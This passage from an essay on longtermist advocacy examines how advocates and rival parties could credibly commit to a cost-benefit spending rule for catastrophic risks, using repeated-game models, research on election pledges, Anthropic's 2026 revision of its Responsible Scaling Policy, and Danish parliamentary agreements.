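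Shulman and Thornley argue partly that the cost-benefit rule and a strong longtermist policy would fund many of the same things. AI safety and measures against engineered pandemics are high priorities for longtermists, and they also save living people cheaply enough to pass a cost-benefit test. Nuclear war is a partial exception. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. A strong longtermist policy would therefore move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect little benefit from this, because a government that followed the rule would already have funded the best measures against AI and pandemic risks.

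The other part is that extra spending brings steeply diminishing returns. Their earlier example of safer research and the Nucleic Acid Observatory is meant to show why. It assumes a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, which gives a combined risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and the observatory would halve the second, so whichever measure is adopted second removes only half as much risk as the one adopted first. Measures that fail the cost-benefit test would come after all those that pass, so they would have less risk left to remove.

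This example shows that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough. After both measures, a quarter of the original risk remains. If a strong longtermist policy could halve the risk twice more, it would remove about 0.94 points in total. The rule would remove 0.75, or 80% of that. Some measures also make each other more useful. An early warning from the observatory, for example, is more useful if hospitals already have good protective equipment. Shulman and Thornley's case depends more heavily on their claim that measures which fail the test do far less to reduce existential risk, for which they give no estimates.

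Jones's model of spending to reduce AI risk offers a rough check. In its main version, people who care only about their own lives spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to reduce a 1% risk of extinction. By Jones's formula, this lowers the risk to about 0.67%, while unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. Selfish spending therefore achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction. Achieving nine-tenths would take about a third of GDP every year for the decade. The returns do diminish steeply, but the rule would leave about a third of the removable risk in place.

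In versions of the model where people acting selfishly would do best to spend nothing, the rule has no effect, although a longtermist could still want to spend a great deal. These results only illustrate what could happen, because Jones assumed the shape of the curve relating spending to risk.

The two policies may differ most over how fast to build AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. When waiting makes the technology safer, the best delay in Bostrom's models is usually less than ten years.

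Jones (2025) finds that people would accept an existential risk of 2% or less in return for faster growth if extra consumption loses value quickly as they get richer. If AI would also halve death rates, they would accept about 25%. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could want to wait much longer, because on that view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk.

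Shulman and Thornley's rule covers which protective measures a government funds. They list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a strong longtermist policy would impose. A longtermist who promised to follow the rule might therefore have to accept a technology launch that they thought reckless, unless citizens were willing to pay for a delay.

Even if the rule leaves much of the existential risk in place, the bargain can still be better for longtermists than exclusion. Suppose that overreaching is worth 50 to the advocate in the game instead of 5, while keeping to the rule still gives 3 and exclusion 0. The penalty for overreach must now exceed 47 to deter it, so the public has less reason to believe the promise. Refusing to promise also becomes more attractive, because it is now the better choice if the public has just over a 6% chance of admitting the advocate anyway,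 compared with more than 60% in the original game. Longtermists who doubt that returns diminish steeply would therefore be more tempted to gamble on gaining power without a promise, or to break one.

### Is a stronger policy democratically unacceptable?

Shulman and Thornley call a strong longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They think a government that tried would lose the support of most citizens. They add that there are clear moral objections to governments implementing such policies.

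Ord, commenting on a draft, objected that the term confuses the claim that a policy would fail with the claim that it would be wrong. He agreed that longtermists have to ask for what is politically feasible, and suggested "democratically infeasible" instead. But he saw nothing undemocratic in a leader acting for the sake of future people, since voters elect representatives to pursue their ideals as well as their interests, and people admire leaders who saw further than the public of their day, as some did in ending slavery.

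Thornley replied that he and Shulman had no objection to speaking up for future people, but did object to governments going significantly beyond what citizens would willingly pay. Ord accepted this objection for extreme cases, such as halving everyone's income to lower existential risk by one in a million. He described a $10 million policy that saves a tenth of a life on average. That is $100 million per life saved, more than eight times the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of saving a life. Governments often adopt inefficient safety policies like this, and Ord did not find them undemocratic. Thornley agreed, saying that a policy is democratically unacceptable only if its cost exceeds citizens' willingness to pay by both a large factor and a large amount of money.

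A democracy could still adopt and keep some policies that go beyond the rule. If citizens would pay $1.65 billion a year for refuges, for example, a government could probably spend $2 billion without losing an election over it. Longtermists therefore need a reason other than democratic acceptability to stop asking for the extra money, and that reason has to be trust. Outsiders can check a promise to stay within the rule if someone has fixed the inputs, but they would struggle to check a promise to go only slightly beyond it.

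Ord also doubted that any serious longtermist proposes the extreme policy. Longtermists can believe there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on people, or give weight to several moral views at once. In his book, he suggested the world should spend at least a hundred times the tiny sum it now spends on existential risks, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target. That target is far below the 8.1% of GDP that is optimal on average in Jones's model for AI risk alone, without counting future generations.

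Thornley answered that the chapter was not aimed at anyone in particular. He said that policymakers who know only the best-known argument, that the future could contain a vast number of good lives, might assume that longtermists want an extreme policy. He added that more moderate arguments do not establish how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Both points are fair, and the admission game requires only that the public fears overreach, even if nobody is planning it. But in that case, longtermists might reassure people just as well by explaining what they want.

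Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose views Bostrom discusses, currently want an indefinite global ban on advanced AI. Their proposal is not necessarily a counterexample, because they think superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone alive, and a cost-benefit analysis that used their risk estimate could well support a ban. They disagree with other people mainly about the size of the risk.

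Another reader of the draft thought it was too conservative about moral change. Most voters today would reject the closure of factory farms, but the reader saw nothing wrong with campaigning for it, because governments would adopt the policy only if the campaign persuaded people, and the policy would then be acceptable. Thornley replied that citizens may campaign to change what is acceptable, and that the moral objection applies only to governments that act before people have changed their minds. The reader thought that governments could sometimes reasonably act that early, for example to protect the climate when voters are too short-sighted to want to pay for it.

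Thornley's reply defends ordinary campaigners well, but the promise would restrict longtermists more. Longtermists who have made it can still try to persuade the public, but unlike opponents of factory farming, who can also press ministers to act before the public agrees, they cannot press ministers to do more than the public would pay for.

### What longtermists may still do

Under the promise, longtermists limit what they ask governments for but can still choose their arguments. Thornley told Ord that campaigners could defend a measure on longtermist grounds if it also passed the rule. This helps because, as Ord complained, cost-benefit arguments bore or repel many people. Longtermists can also work for cost-sharing agreements between countries, which Shulman and Thornley think would justify measures such as the switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy. The promise covers only politics,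 so a longtermist donor can still build a refuge with private money.

Above all, longtermists can try to raise the rule's ceiling by persuading their fellow citizens to care more about future generations. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic about this, citing a survey in which people tended to judge that creating happy people is good. They also point out that environmentalism, which owes much to concern for future generations, grew from a fringe movement into a major moral cause in about six decades.

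However, sixty years may be too slow for AI. If half of this century's AI risk falls before about 2050, as the newer forecasts discussed above imply, much of the extra money would arrive after the most dangerous period. Longtermists who consider AI the main threat would have to rely mostly on measures that already pass the test because they protect people alive today.

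## What makes an advocate's commitment believable

A longtermist who promises to stay within the CBA-plus-AWTP rule has to convince people who cannot verify their intentions. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists advocate the rule now, act on it in politics, and help write it into executive orders, regulations and statutes. They also suggest earning a reputation for cooperation by backing measures with broad appeal. An advocate who secretly planned to go beyond the rule could do all of this too, at least for a while.

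### What good behaviour reveals

Speaking for the rule is easy, so it is weak evidence of commitment. Acting on it should be stronger evidence, but governments currently spend so little that the promise to follow it is hardly ever tested. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. Their package would cost roughly ten times as much in each area. An honest advocate and one who planned to ask eventually for more than the rule justifies would therefore make the same requests for years. Their requests would differ only after the government had funded everything the rule justifies, and by then both would have influence.

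An advocate can show restraint earlier by turning down something they want. They might oppose a refuge programme that costs more than citizens would pay, or publicly correct an ally who counted future generations in a cost-benefit calculation.

Support for a law is similarly hard to interpret. Spending is now far below what the rule would justify, so a law enforcing the rule would increase spending, and even an advocate who wanted unlimited spending would welcome that as a first step. Outsiders can treat their support as evidence of commitment to the rule only if they work as hard for the ceiling on spending as for the minimum. Even then, the law would bind the government, and the advocate could still ask legislators to amend it.

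### Paying up front and tying one's hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by limiting their own choices. In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise to stay silent, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. Advocates who want the public's trust are in the victim's position, and have to give the public a way to hurt them if they break their word.

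Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to convince other states that they mean what they say. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public pledge that would anger people at home if broken. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever they do next, for example by mobilising troops. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. Leaders who tie their hands change what they will later want to do, while sinking costs can only reveal what they already want.

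In the one-shot game of admission, an advocate who keeps to the rule gains 3 and one who overreaches gains 5. Suppose the public demands a payment of 4 before it admits anyone, perhaps as a donation to hospitals. The honest advocate would refuse, while the other would pay and still come out 1 ahead, so the public would admit only the advocate who overreaches. If the public instead penalised advocates for breaking the rule, an honest advocate would lose nothing.

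Payments up front work better if the public can remove an advocate who overreaches. If removal comes after one term, an advocate who overreaches collects 5 in total, while an honest one who stays for three terms collects 9. A payment of 6 would then deter only the advocate who planned to overreach.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of costly signal and tests all four in experiments. Each type made people more credible when the costs were high, but only "reducible costs", which the signaller can later reduce, did so when the costs were low. An advocate could similarly leave a deposit with a third party, who would return it after some years of good conduct.

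### How much a reputation can hold

A reputation binds an advocate if losing it would reduce their future influence. To see how strongly, suppose that the public and the advocate play the game of admission again in every period. The numbers are illustrative, as before. If the advocate overreaches, the public finds out with probability *q* in each period and then excludes them for good. (In the one-shot game, *q* was instead the chance that the advocate would keep to the rule.) The advocate multiplies the next period's payoff by a weight *w*, so if *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

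Overreaching once brings in an extra 2. It also puts at risk a payoff of 3 in every later period, which is worth 3*w*/(1 − *w*) today. Keeping to the rule pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × 3*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, which gives *w* ≥ 2/(2 + 3*q*)

The table shows the smallest weight that keeps the advocate honest, first with the original payoff of 5 for overreach and then with a payoff of 50.

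| Chance of detection per period | Overreach worth 5 | Overreach worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.987 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.997 |

Detection matters a lot when the temptation is modest. An advocate whose weight is 0.8 will keep to the rule if the public catches one breach in five, but not if it catches one in twenty. False accusations weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest advocate may lose their influence anyway. If the public wrongly excludes honest advocates 5% of the time, the weight an advocate needs to keep to the rule at a detection rate of 20% rises from 0.77 to 0.85.

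Many longtermists refuse to discount the future merely because it is later, but the weight they give the next period also depends on whether they expect their influence to matter then. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will settle humanity's future before the next period has a weight of at most 0.7, which is too low for a believable commitment at a detection rate of 20%.

As the gain from overreach grows, the required weight approaches 1. If overreach is worth a million, even an advocate who is certain to be caught needs a weight of 0.999997. An actor who sees astronomical value in breaking the rule is therefore the hardest to bind by reputation.

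However, caring enormously about the future does not by itself create this problem. An advocate who thinks the rule also does an astronomical amount of good would lose an astronomical amount by being excluded, so what matters is the ratio of the value of overreach to the value of keeping to the rule. A rough check using Jones's model suggests that selfish spending achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in AI risk. Overreach would then be worth at most one and a half times as much as keeping to the rule, and a weight of 0.71 would be enough at a detection rate of 20%.

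The dangerous advocate is one who believes that the rule leaves most of the risk in place and that breaking it once could remove that risk permanently. If they could secure an irreversible ban on a technology within one term, they would hardly care about being excluded afterwards. Better detection does little to deter them, so the public would have to limit how much any one advocate can obtain before others have a chance to object.

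### How often parties keep their promises

In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. But *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments later did, and found that parties in government at least partly kept a clear majority of their pledges. In the United States, the president's party kept over 60% on average.

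In an earlier draft, which covered 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues report that governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their pledges. In Britain, where every government in the sample was a single party with a majority, the figure was 86%. Parties in coalitions did worse because they had to bargain with their partners.

The researchers counted only pledges specific enough to test, and checked them against laws, decrees, budgets and other records. When seven of them judged the same 40 pledges, any two agreed 93% of the time on whether the party had kept them. Agreement was lower on which statements were pledges in the first place, averaging 74% among nine researchers who read part of the same Canadian manifesto. An advocate who wants to make a promise others can check should therefore take most care over its wording.

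Governing parties kept 89% of their pledges to leave something as it was and 56% of their pledges to change something (the second figure is calculated from the draft's totals). This is mildly encouraging, because an advocate who promises to ask for no more than the rule allows is also promising restraint. But a government can often keep things as they are by doing nothing, while an advocate would have to resist the temptation to ask for more, which grows with their influence.

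People also break promises because circumstances change. Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept?*, find that governing parties keep fewer pledges when their countries are more exposed to the world economy, yet do not make fewer pledges to allow for this. In 2022, for example, the Australian Labor Party won office after pledging to keep tax cuts that its opponents had already put into law. In January 2024, after inflation and interest rates had risen, it redirected part of the money from high earners to people on lower incomes. The prime minister blamed events overseas. Voters had to judge whether this was a broken promise or a sensible response to new conditions. The public would have to make the same judgement about an advocate who asked for more money after a new pathogen appeared.

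Voters seem to punish parties moderately for breaking promises. Matthieß (2020), in *Retrospective pledge voting*, studied 69 elections in 14 countries and estimated that a governing party loses about seven percentage points of the vote at the next election if it keeps half its pledges, and about two if it keeps 80%. This correlation may not be causal, because popular or competent governments may both keep more promises and win more votes. Parties can also avoid punishment by making vague promises. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson, in *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization*, argue that parties choose ambiguous wording because voters are unlikely to see later policies as a breach of it.

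Advisers, donors and campaign groups never face an election, so we can infer little from this evidence about whether they would keep a promise. Voluntary commitments by companies are a closer comparison, since outsiders can punish a breach only by withdrawing their trust and cooperation.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pause training new models, or delay their release, if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause.

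Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put the higher-level safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

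Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It replaced the stricter commitments with public goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a promise to report on its models' risks every three to six months. By 26 May, it had revised the new policy three more times.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. In terms of the game, a harsher penalty can lower the chance of detection when the promiser judges its own conduct, because it gives the promiser more reason not to find a breach. Advocates who faced permanent exclusion for breaking the rule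 would likewise be tempted to adjust their risk estimates until each request passed.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise that others had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with admitting the change before it broke the old policy, but thinks the change will make trust and coordination harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy.

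The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. It also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund describe as a footnote that made all the commitments conditional in principle. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the promise was the written policy or what employees said about it.

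Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account. Reputation can bind people only if a good reason doesn't excuse a broken promise. Almost anyone who breaks a promise can offer a reason, and if outsiders waive the penalty for good ones, they will spend their time arguing about reasons. Karnofsky would rather they judged each change on its merits, because a rigid promise made in ignorance can force people to do something harmful. For a promise about the spending rule, the best answer to both concerns is to state the exceptions in advance and let someone other than the advocate decide when they apply.

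The case supports Ord's worry about consequentialists who trade promises. Anthropic defended the change mainly by its expected results, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. An advocate who came to think the spending rule was making the world less safe could make the same kind of argument. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading AI companies by pausing, while an advocate who keeps to the rule gives up little as long as governments spend far less than the rule would justify.

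### Who can sign for a movement

Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists should commit themselves, but do not explain who would make the commitment. Longtermists have no leader or membership list, so nobody can promise on behalf of all of them. Anthropic at least had a board that could adopt a policy for the whole company.

If outsiders treat longtermists as one group, their promise holds only if every member keeps it. If 100 independent advocates each have a 99% chance of keeping to the rule, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. The incentives are also poor, because someone who breaks the rule gets what they asked for, while everyone shares the loss of trust. The Californian campaign for a pandemic tax lost trust because of Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, which had nothing to do with pandemics.

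Separate pledges by named people and organisations would let the public exclude one advocate and keep working with the rest. But a respectable institute could keep its pledge while a sister group with the same donors asks for more. A useful pledge would have to cover what its signatories pay others to request, and it would have to cover their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments that he later helped to undo.

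### Partial remedies

Several devices could make a breach easier to detect or more expensive. None of them would bind everyone.

| Device | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | An organisation adopts the rule in its founding document and needs outside consent to change it | Staff can leave and lobby under another name |
| Grant conditions | A donor stops funding groups that ask for more than the rule allows | Nobody binds the donor |
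| Published test | Advocates attach a cost-benefit calculation to every policy request | They can choose favourable inputs |
| Lobbying disclosure | Advocates publish what they ask of officials, including in private | They can leave conversations out |
| Outside audit | A reviewer compares requests with the rule | The advocate may choose the reviewer and limit what they see |
| Coalition partners | Allies with other priorities leave publicly after a breach | The advocate may stop needing them |

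Grant conditions come closest to solving the problem of collecting signatures. Where a few donors pay for most of a movement's work, a handful of agreements could cover hundreds of people. But one donor who changed their mind could also release all of them from their commitments at once.

A published test is of little use unless advocates also disclose their lobbying, because they could apply the test only to their public requests. Readers of a list of meetings would also need the test to judge what advocates asked for. Legally required disclosure would not be enough in the United States, where lobbyists must report the issues and bills they worked on and how much they spent, but not what they asked for. Advocates would also have to publish the amount they requested and the calculation behind it, and let someone else set the inputs to that calculation.

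Anthropic's new policy shows how limited an outside audit can be. A third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But the policy requires outside review of risk reports only when, according to Williams and Freund, the model is highly capable and the report has significant redactions. They object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them. Advocates for catastrophe spending would find reviewers more easily, since many economists can check a cost-benefit analysis, though few could check its risk estimates.

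Coalition partners have an advantage over auditors because they have their own reasons to object. A taxpayers' association might support pandemic defences that pass the test and oppose anything beyond them. If its staff attend the meetings with officials, they will hear private requests that a published record could miss. The association can also leave the coalition without anyone's permission. Losing a partner hurts an advocate who needs its support to win a new budget every year, but may not hurt one who has already secured a permanent fund or a long appointment.

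## How rival parties can keep to one rule without an enforcer

Even if advocates keep their own promise, they cannot make the next government follow the CBA-plus-AWTP rule. That government may still follow it out of self-interest if its members expect to lose office one day, because a party that ignores the rule while in power encourages its rival to do the same. If each party prefers the rule to policy that swings between its own preference and its rival's, both can gain by following it, and they may not need a court to enforce it.

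### Alesina's two parties

Alberto Alesina applied this idea to inflation and unemployment in *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-Party System as a Repeated Game* (1987), which models two parties with different aims for each. Workers and employers agree wages before an election without knowing who will win, so they plan for an inflation rate somewhere between the parties' preferred rates. If the party that tolerates more inflation wins, prices rise faster than planned, labour becomes cheaper and the economy booms. If the other party wins, the economy slows. Alesina's survey *Macroeconomics and Politics* (1988) explains that wages adjust later in the term, when everyone knows whose policy to expect. The parties could reduce or remove these swings by committing to a common rule. Reputation could have the same effect, because the parties face each other and the public repeatedly.

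In *Credibility and policy convergence in a two-party system with rational voters* (1988), Alesina argues that a party that cares about policy will do what it likes after winning a one-off election, so voters have no reason to believe its promises of moderation. If elections repeat, a party may stay moderate to protect its reputation. But repetition only makes moderation possible, as Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) note in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* If the parties and voters expect no compromise, each party can end up following its own preferences after every election, even when both parties care a great deal about the future. A written spending rule could help by giving both parties the same idea of what restraint means.

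### How often a party must expect to lose

A simple example with invented figures shows when a party does better by keeping to the rule. One party wants to spend $20 billion a year on preventing catastrophes, the other wants $60 billion, and the rule sets spending at $40 billion. On a scale where the parties' ideal policies are −1 and +1, the rule is at 0. If a party's loss is the square of the distance between actual policy and its ideal, each party loses 1 per term under the rule, 0 under its own policy and 4 under its rival's.

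Suppose a party holds power with probability *p* in every term, and multiplies the next term's losses by a weight *w*, as the advocate did in the repeated game of admission. If it breaks the rule while in office, it saves 1 this term. Its rival then stops cooperating, and from the next term on, whoever holds power follows its own preference. The party's average loss in each later term becomes 4(1 − *p*) instead of 1. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if the later losses outweigh the saving:

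*w*/(1 − *w*) × [4(1 − *p*) − 1] ≥ 1, which gives *w* ≥ 1/[4(1 − *p*)]

A party with an even chance of power must put a weight of at least 0.50 on the future to keep to the rule. If its chance is 70%, it needs a weight of 0.83, while its rival, with a 30% chance, needs only 0.36, so the rule's survival depends on the stronger party's patience. At a 75% chance or higher, no weight is enough, because the party expects to lose no more from open conflict than from the compromise.

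For comparison, a party that discounts the future at 3% a year gives the next four-year term a weight of 0.89, and one that discounts at 7% gives it 0.76. The second party would keep to the rule against an equal rival, but not if it expected to win 70% of the time. Individual leaders may be less patient than their parties. A leader who discounts at 3% and has an even chance of leaving politics after each term gives the next term a weight of 0.44, which is too low to sustain the rule even between equal rivals. Alesina and Spear analyse this conflict between politicians and their party, which includes later generations of candidates, and suggest that transfers between generations could ease it.

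A party that expects to stay dominant has no selfish reason to accept a rule halfway between the two sides, but it might accept one closer to its own preference. If the dominant party has an 80% chance of holding power in each term, and the rule is a third of the way from the middle to that party's ideal, both parties will keep to the rule at a weight of 0.56. The rule would then support spending of about $33 billion a year if the thrifty party is dominant, and about $47 billion if the other party is. The parties could bargain over the rule by negotiating the inputs to cost-benefit analysis, although such analysis is supposed to leave no room for bargaining. If reformers insist on strictly neutral inputs, the dominant party may refuse any rule.

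Why a party expects to win also matters. The table compares two cases and gives the smallest weight at which the party in power keeps to the original $40 billion rule.

| Chance of winning the next term | Voters favour the same party every time | Voters favour whichever party is in power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 80% | Never | 0.71 |
| 90% | Never | 0.83 |

A party that owes its lead to being in office has more to fear from losing an election, because one loss could shut it out for a long time. Even so, compromise becomes harder as governments become harder to remove. *Political Compromise* (Acemoglu 2017) presents a more general version of this result, from work with Golosov and Tsyvinski. When a ruling group is likely to keep power, the other groups get fewer chances to punish it for taking too much.

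Voters could instead punish a party that breaks the rule. In another model in Acemoglu's lecture, they support a party only while it follows the policy that a majority prefers, and switch permanently to its rival if it departs from that policy. With the figures above, this threat would keep a party to the rule at a weight of just 0.25, however dominant the party had been. The threat is also stronger when the rival's policy is further from the party's own, so sharp disagreement can make compromise easier. But voters would have to notice the breach and care enough to change their vote, and few of them follow government spending on things like ventilator maintenance.

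### When the balance of power shifts

The odds of winning rarely stay fixed, and *A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) models what happens when they change. Two parties share a pie of fixed size in every period, and the party in power has the final say over the split. Each party's strength rises and falls by chance, but its strength next period depends on its strength now. Dixit and colleagues look for the best divisions that neither party would gain by overturning.

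A party that grows stronger can demand a larger share, because it has less to fear from a breakdown. In the published version of *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), its share need not shrink as soon as it weakens, because the share depends partly on whether the party in power has been stronger at some point since it last took office. As with insurance, both sides prefer steady shares and adjust them only when one of them would otherwise walk away. This suggests that parties would revise a spending rule after large shifts in power and then leave it alone for some time.

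Dixit and colleagues also find that supermajority requirements, which are meant to restrain those in power, can lead to less compromise. The spending example shows one way this could happen. Suppose that changing the rule takes two-thirds of the legislature, and one party wins that many seats. It can replace the rule with its own policy, which stays in place until its rival wins two-thirds. If each party has a 10% chance per term of displacing the other's policy, the party needs a weight of 0.83 to keep to the rule. With simple majorities and even odds, it would need only 0.50. The requirement does stop every government with a smaller majority from changing the rule, so its value depends on how often one party wins two-thirds of the seats.

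*On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009) finds that legislators in its model can sustain a compromise only if they are neither too patient nor too impatient. The range of patience that works is wider in larger legislatures.

*Two-Party Competition with Persistent Policies* (Forand, 2010) assumes that a government has to defend its record at the next election while the opposition is free to choose a new platform. An opposition party moves towards the centre partly to force its rival to do the same later. The parties approach each other step by step, but if they start far apart, they stop before they meet. Near the centre, a party bears the full loss from a concession immediately, while its gain from the rival's answering concession comes later and counts for less. On this account, two parties might narrow their differences over spending on catastrophic risk for decades without settling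 on the same budget.

### How well catastrophe policy fits

In these models one party's gain is largely the other's loss, whereas a pandemic would kill supporters of both. A shared interest in safety should bring the parties' ideal budgets closer together. This does not change the weight they must give the future to keep to the rule, because the temptation to break it and the harm from retaliation shrink in proportion. If the ideal budgets were $38 billion and $42 billion, the threshold for two equal parties would still be 0.50. But the temptation would be a hundredth of its former size, so a little embarrassment or the trouble of rewriting a budget could outweigh it.

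Swings in policy are also unusually wasteful in this field. California's mobile hospitals, for example, provided neither lasting protection nor the full saving. If each party lost an extra 0.5 per term to such waste after a breakdown, even a party with an 80% chance of power in every term would keep to the rule at a weight of 0.77.

Compromise is also harder when breaches are difficult to identify. A rival cannot retaliate against a breach it does not notice, and a government can keep the rule on paper while lowering its estimate of the risk. If the rival catches only one breach in five, an evenly matched party needs a weight of 0.83. The rival may also mistake an honest change of estimate for a breach and abandon the rule, which is another reason to settle in advance who estimates the risk.

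The second difficulty arises when voters come to identify a policy with one party. The other party can then win support by scrapping it, whatever its merits. If that support is worth as much to a party as the change in policy, the threshold between equals rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Over time, this identification may also push the parties' ideal budgets further apart, which makes both more tempted to break the rule.

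### Evidence from the US House of Representatives

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of compromise in House members' voting records from 1946 to 1995. If candidates moderate their policies to win, those with a stronger electoral position should feel freer to vote as they please. This is hard to test because stronger candidates usually also come from different kinds of district.

To get around this, the researchers used 915 cases in which the Democrat had won between 48% and 52% of the vote. Chance largely decides such races, but winning one raises a party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points. On an index of liberal voting, Democrats who narrowly won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who narrowly won. If members follow their own preferences, a narrow Democratic win should raise the score of whoever holds the seat after the next election by about 22.8 points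 (0.48 × 47.6, before rounding). The actual difference was 21.2 points.

A stronger electoral position changed which party held the seat but had almost no effect on how its members voted. The gap between the parties' voting records rules out full agreement, and because electoral strength barely changed those records, a partial bargain also looks unlikely. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button 2018) used newer methods and data up to 2012 and got the same result.

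*How Do Voters Matter?* reports contrary evidence from three decades of redrawn district boundaries. When a district gained Democratic voters, its representative voted further to the left, and this was only partly because a Democrat was more likely to win the seat. The two findings may be compatible, since redrawing a boundary changes a district's voters, while a narrow win changes only who holds the seat.

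None of this research directly tests an agreement between parties. A single member of the House cannot deliver a national policy and so has little to offer in a bargain. Lee and colleagues point out that primaries, in which each party chooses its candidate, may shape policy more than general elections do. Still, their results give reason not to assume that American parties will come to restrain themselves merely because they take turns in power.

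### Written agreements in Denmark

Danish parties in parliament make written agreements to pass certain laws and then not change them. Such an agreement, called a *forlig*, is informal but binding. Denmark has usually had minority governments, which need votes from other parties to legislate.

*Om normer for politiske forlig* (Rosenkilde 2016), a note for the leadership of the Danish parliament, sets out the unwritten rules for agreements between parties. Parties to an agreement must support it loyally and may not make rival deals on the same subject. Each party can veto any change to the agreement, even one that a majority of parliament wants. If the agreement has no end date, a party that wants to leave must explicitly say so before an election. The others can continue without it, but the agreement lapses if they lose their majority. There is no formal penalty for a breach, but a party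 that breaks its word risks criticism in front of voters and harder negotiations in future.

These rules address several weaknesses of an unspoken bargain. The text defines what counts as a breach, and some agreements have a group in which the parties monitor how ministers carry them out. According to the political scientist Flemming Juul Christiansen, a withdrawal takes effect only after the election, which gives voters a chance to judge it. Christiansen adds in *Politiske forlig og deres påvirkning af det danske demokrati* that parties talk less in public about a subject once they have an agreement on it, and that broad agreements make divisive issues less contentious. That should help to stop a policy from becoming identified with one party, though it also means less public debate.

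The parties developed these rules gradually and for selfish reasons. *Etableringen af politiske forlig som parlamentarisk praksis* (Pedersen 2011) traces the first agreement to 1865 and quotes an opponent who in 1880 called a later one poison for parliamentary life. A politician first stated the veto explicitly in 1914. The parties began to write it into the agreements in the 1970s, after an election had doubled the number of parties in parliament. The older parties had no experience with the newcomers that would let them trust them, so they wanted the terms in writing.

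Christiansen counted 115 agreements in force in February 2021, only about a fifth of which had an end date, and describes breaches as extremely rare. Many agreements outlast the governments that made them. Of the 67 agreements from 2001 to 2010 that were in force in 2011, 28 were still in force in 2023, according to figures in Christensen, *Forligsparlamentarismen, ministerstyret og centraladministrationen*. The evidence is weaker than it looks because some agreements, such as one from 2019 on the state's purchase of elephants, cover matters that no later government would bother to undo.

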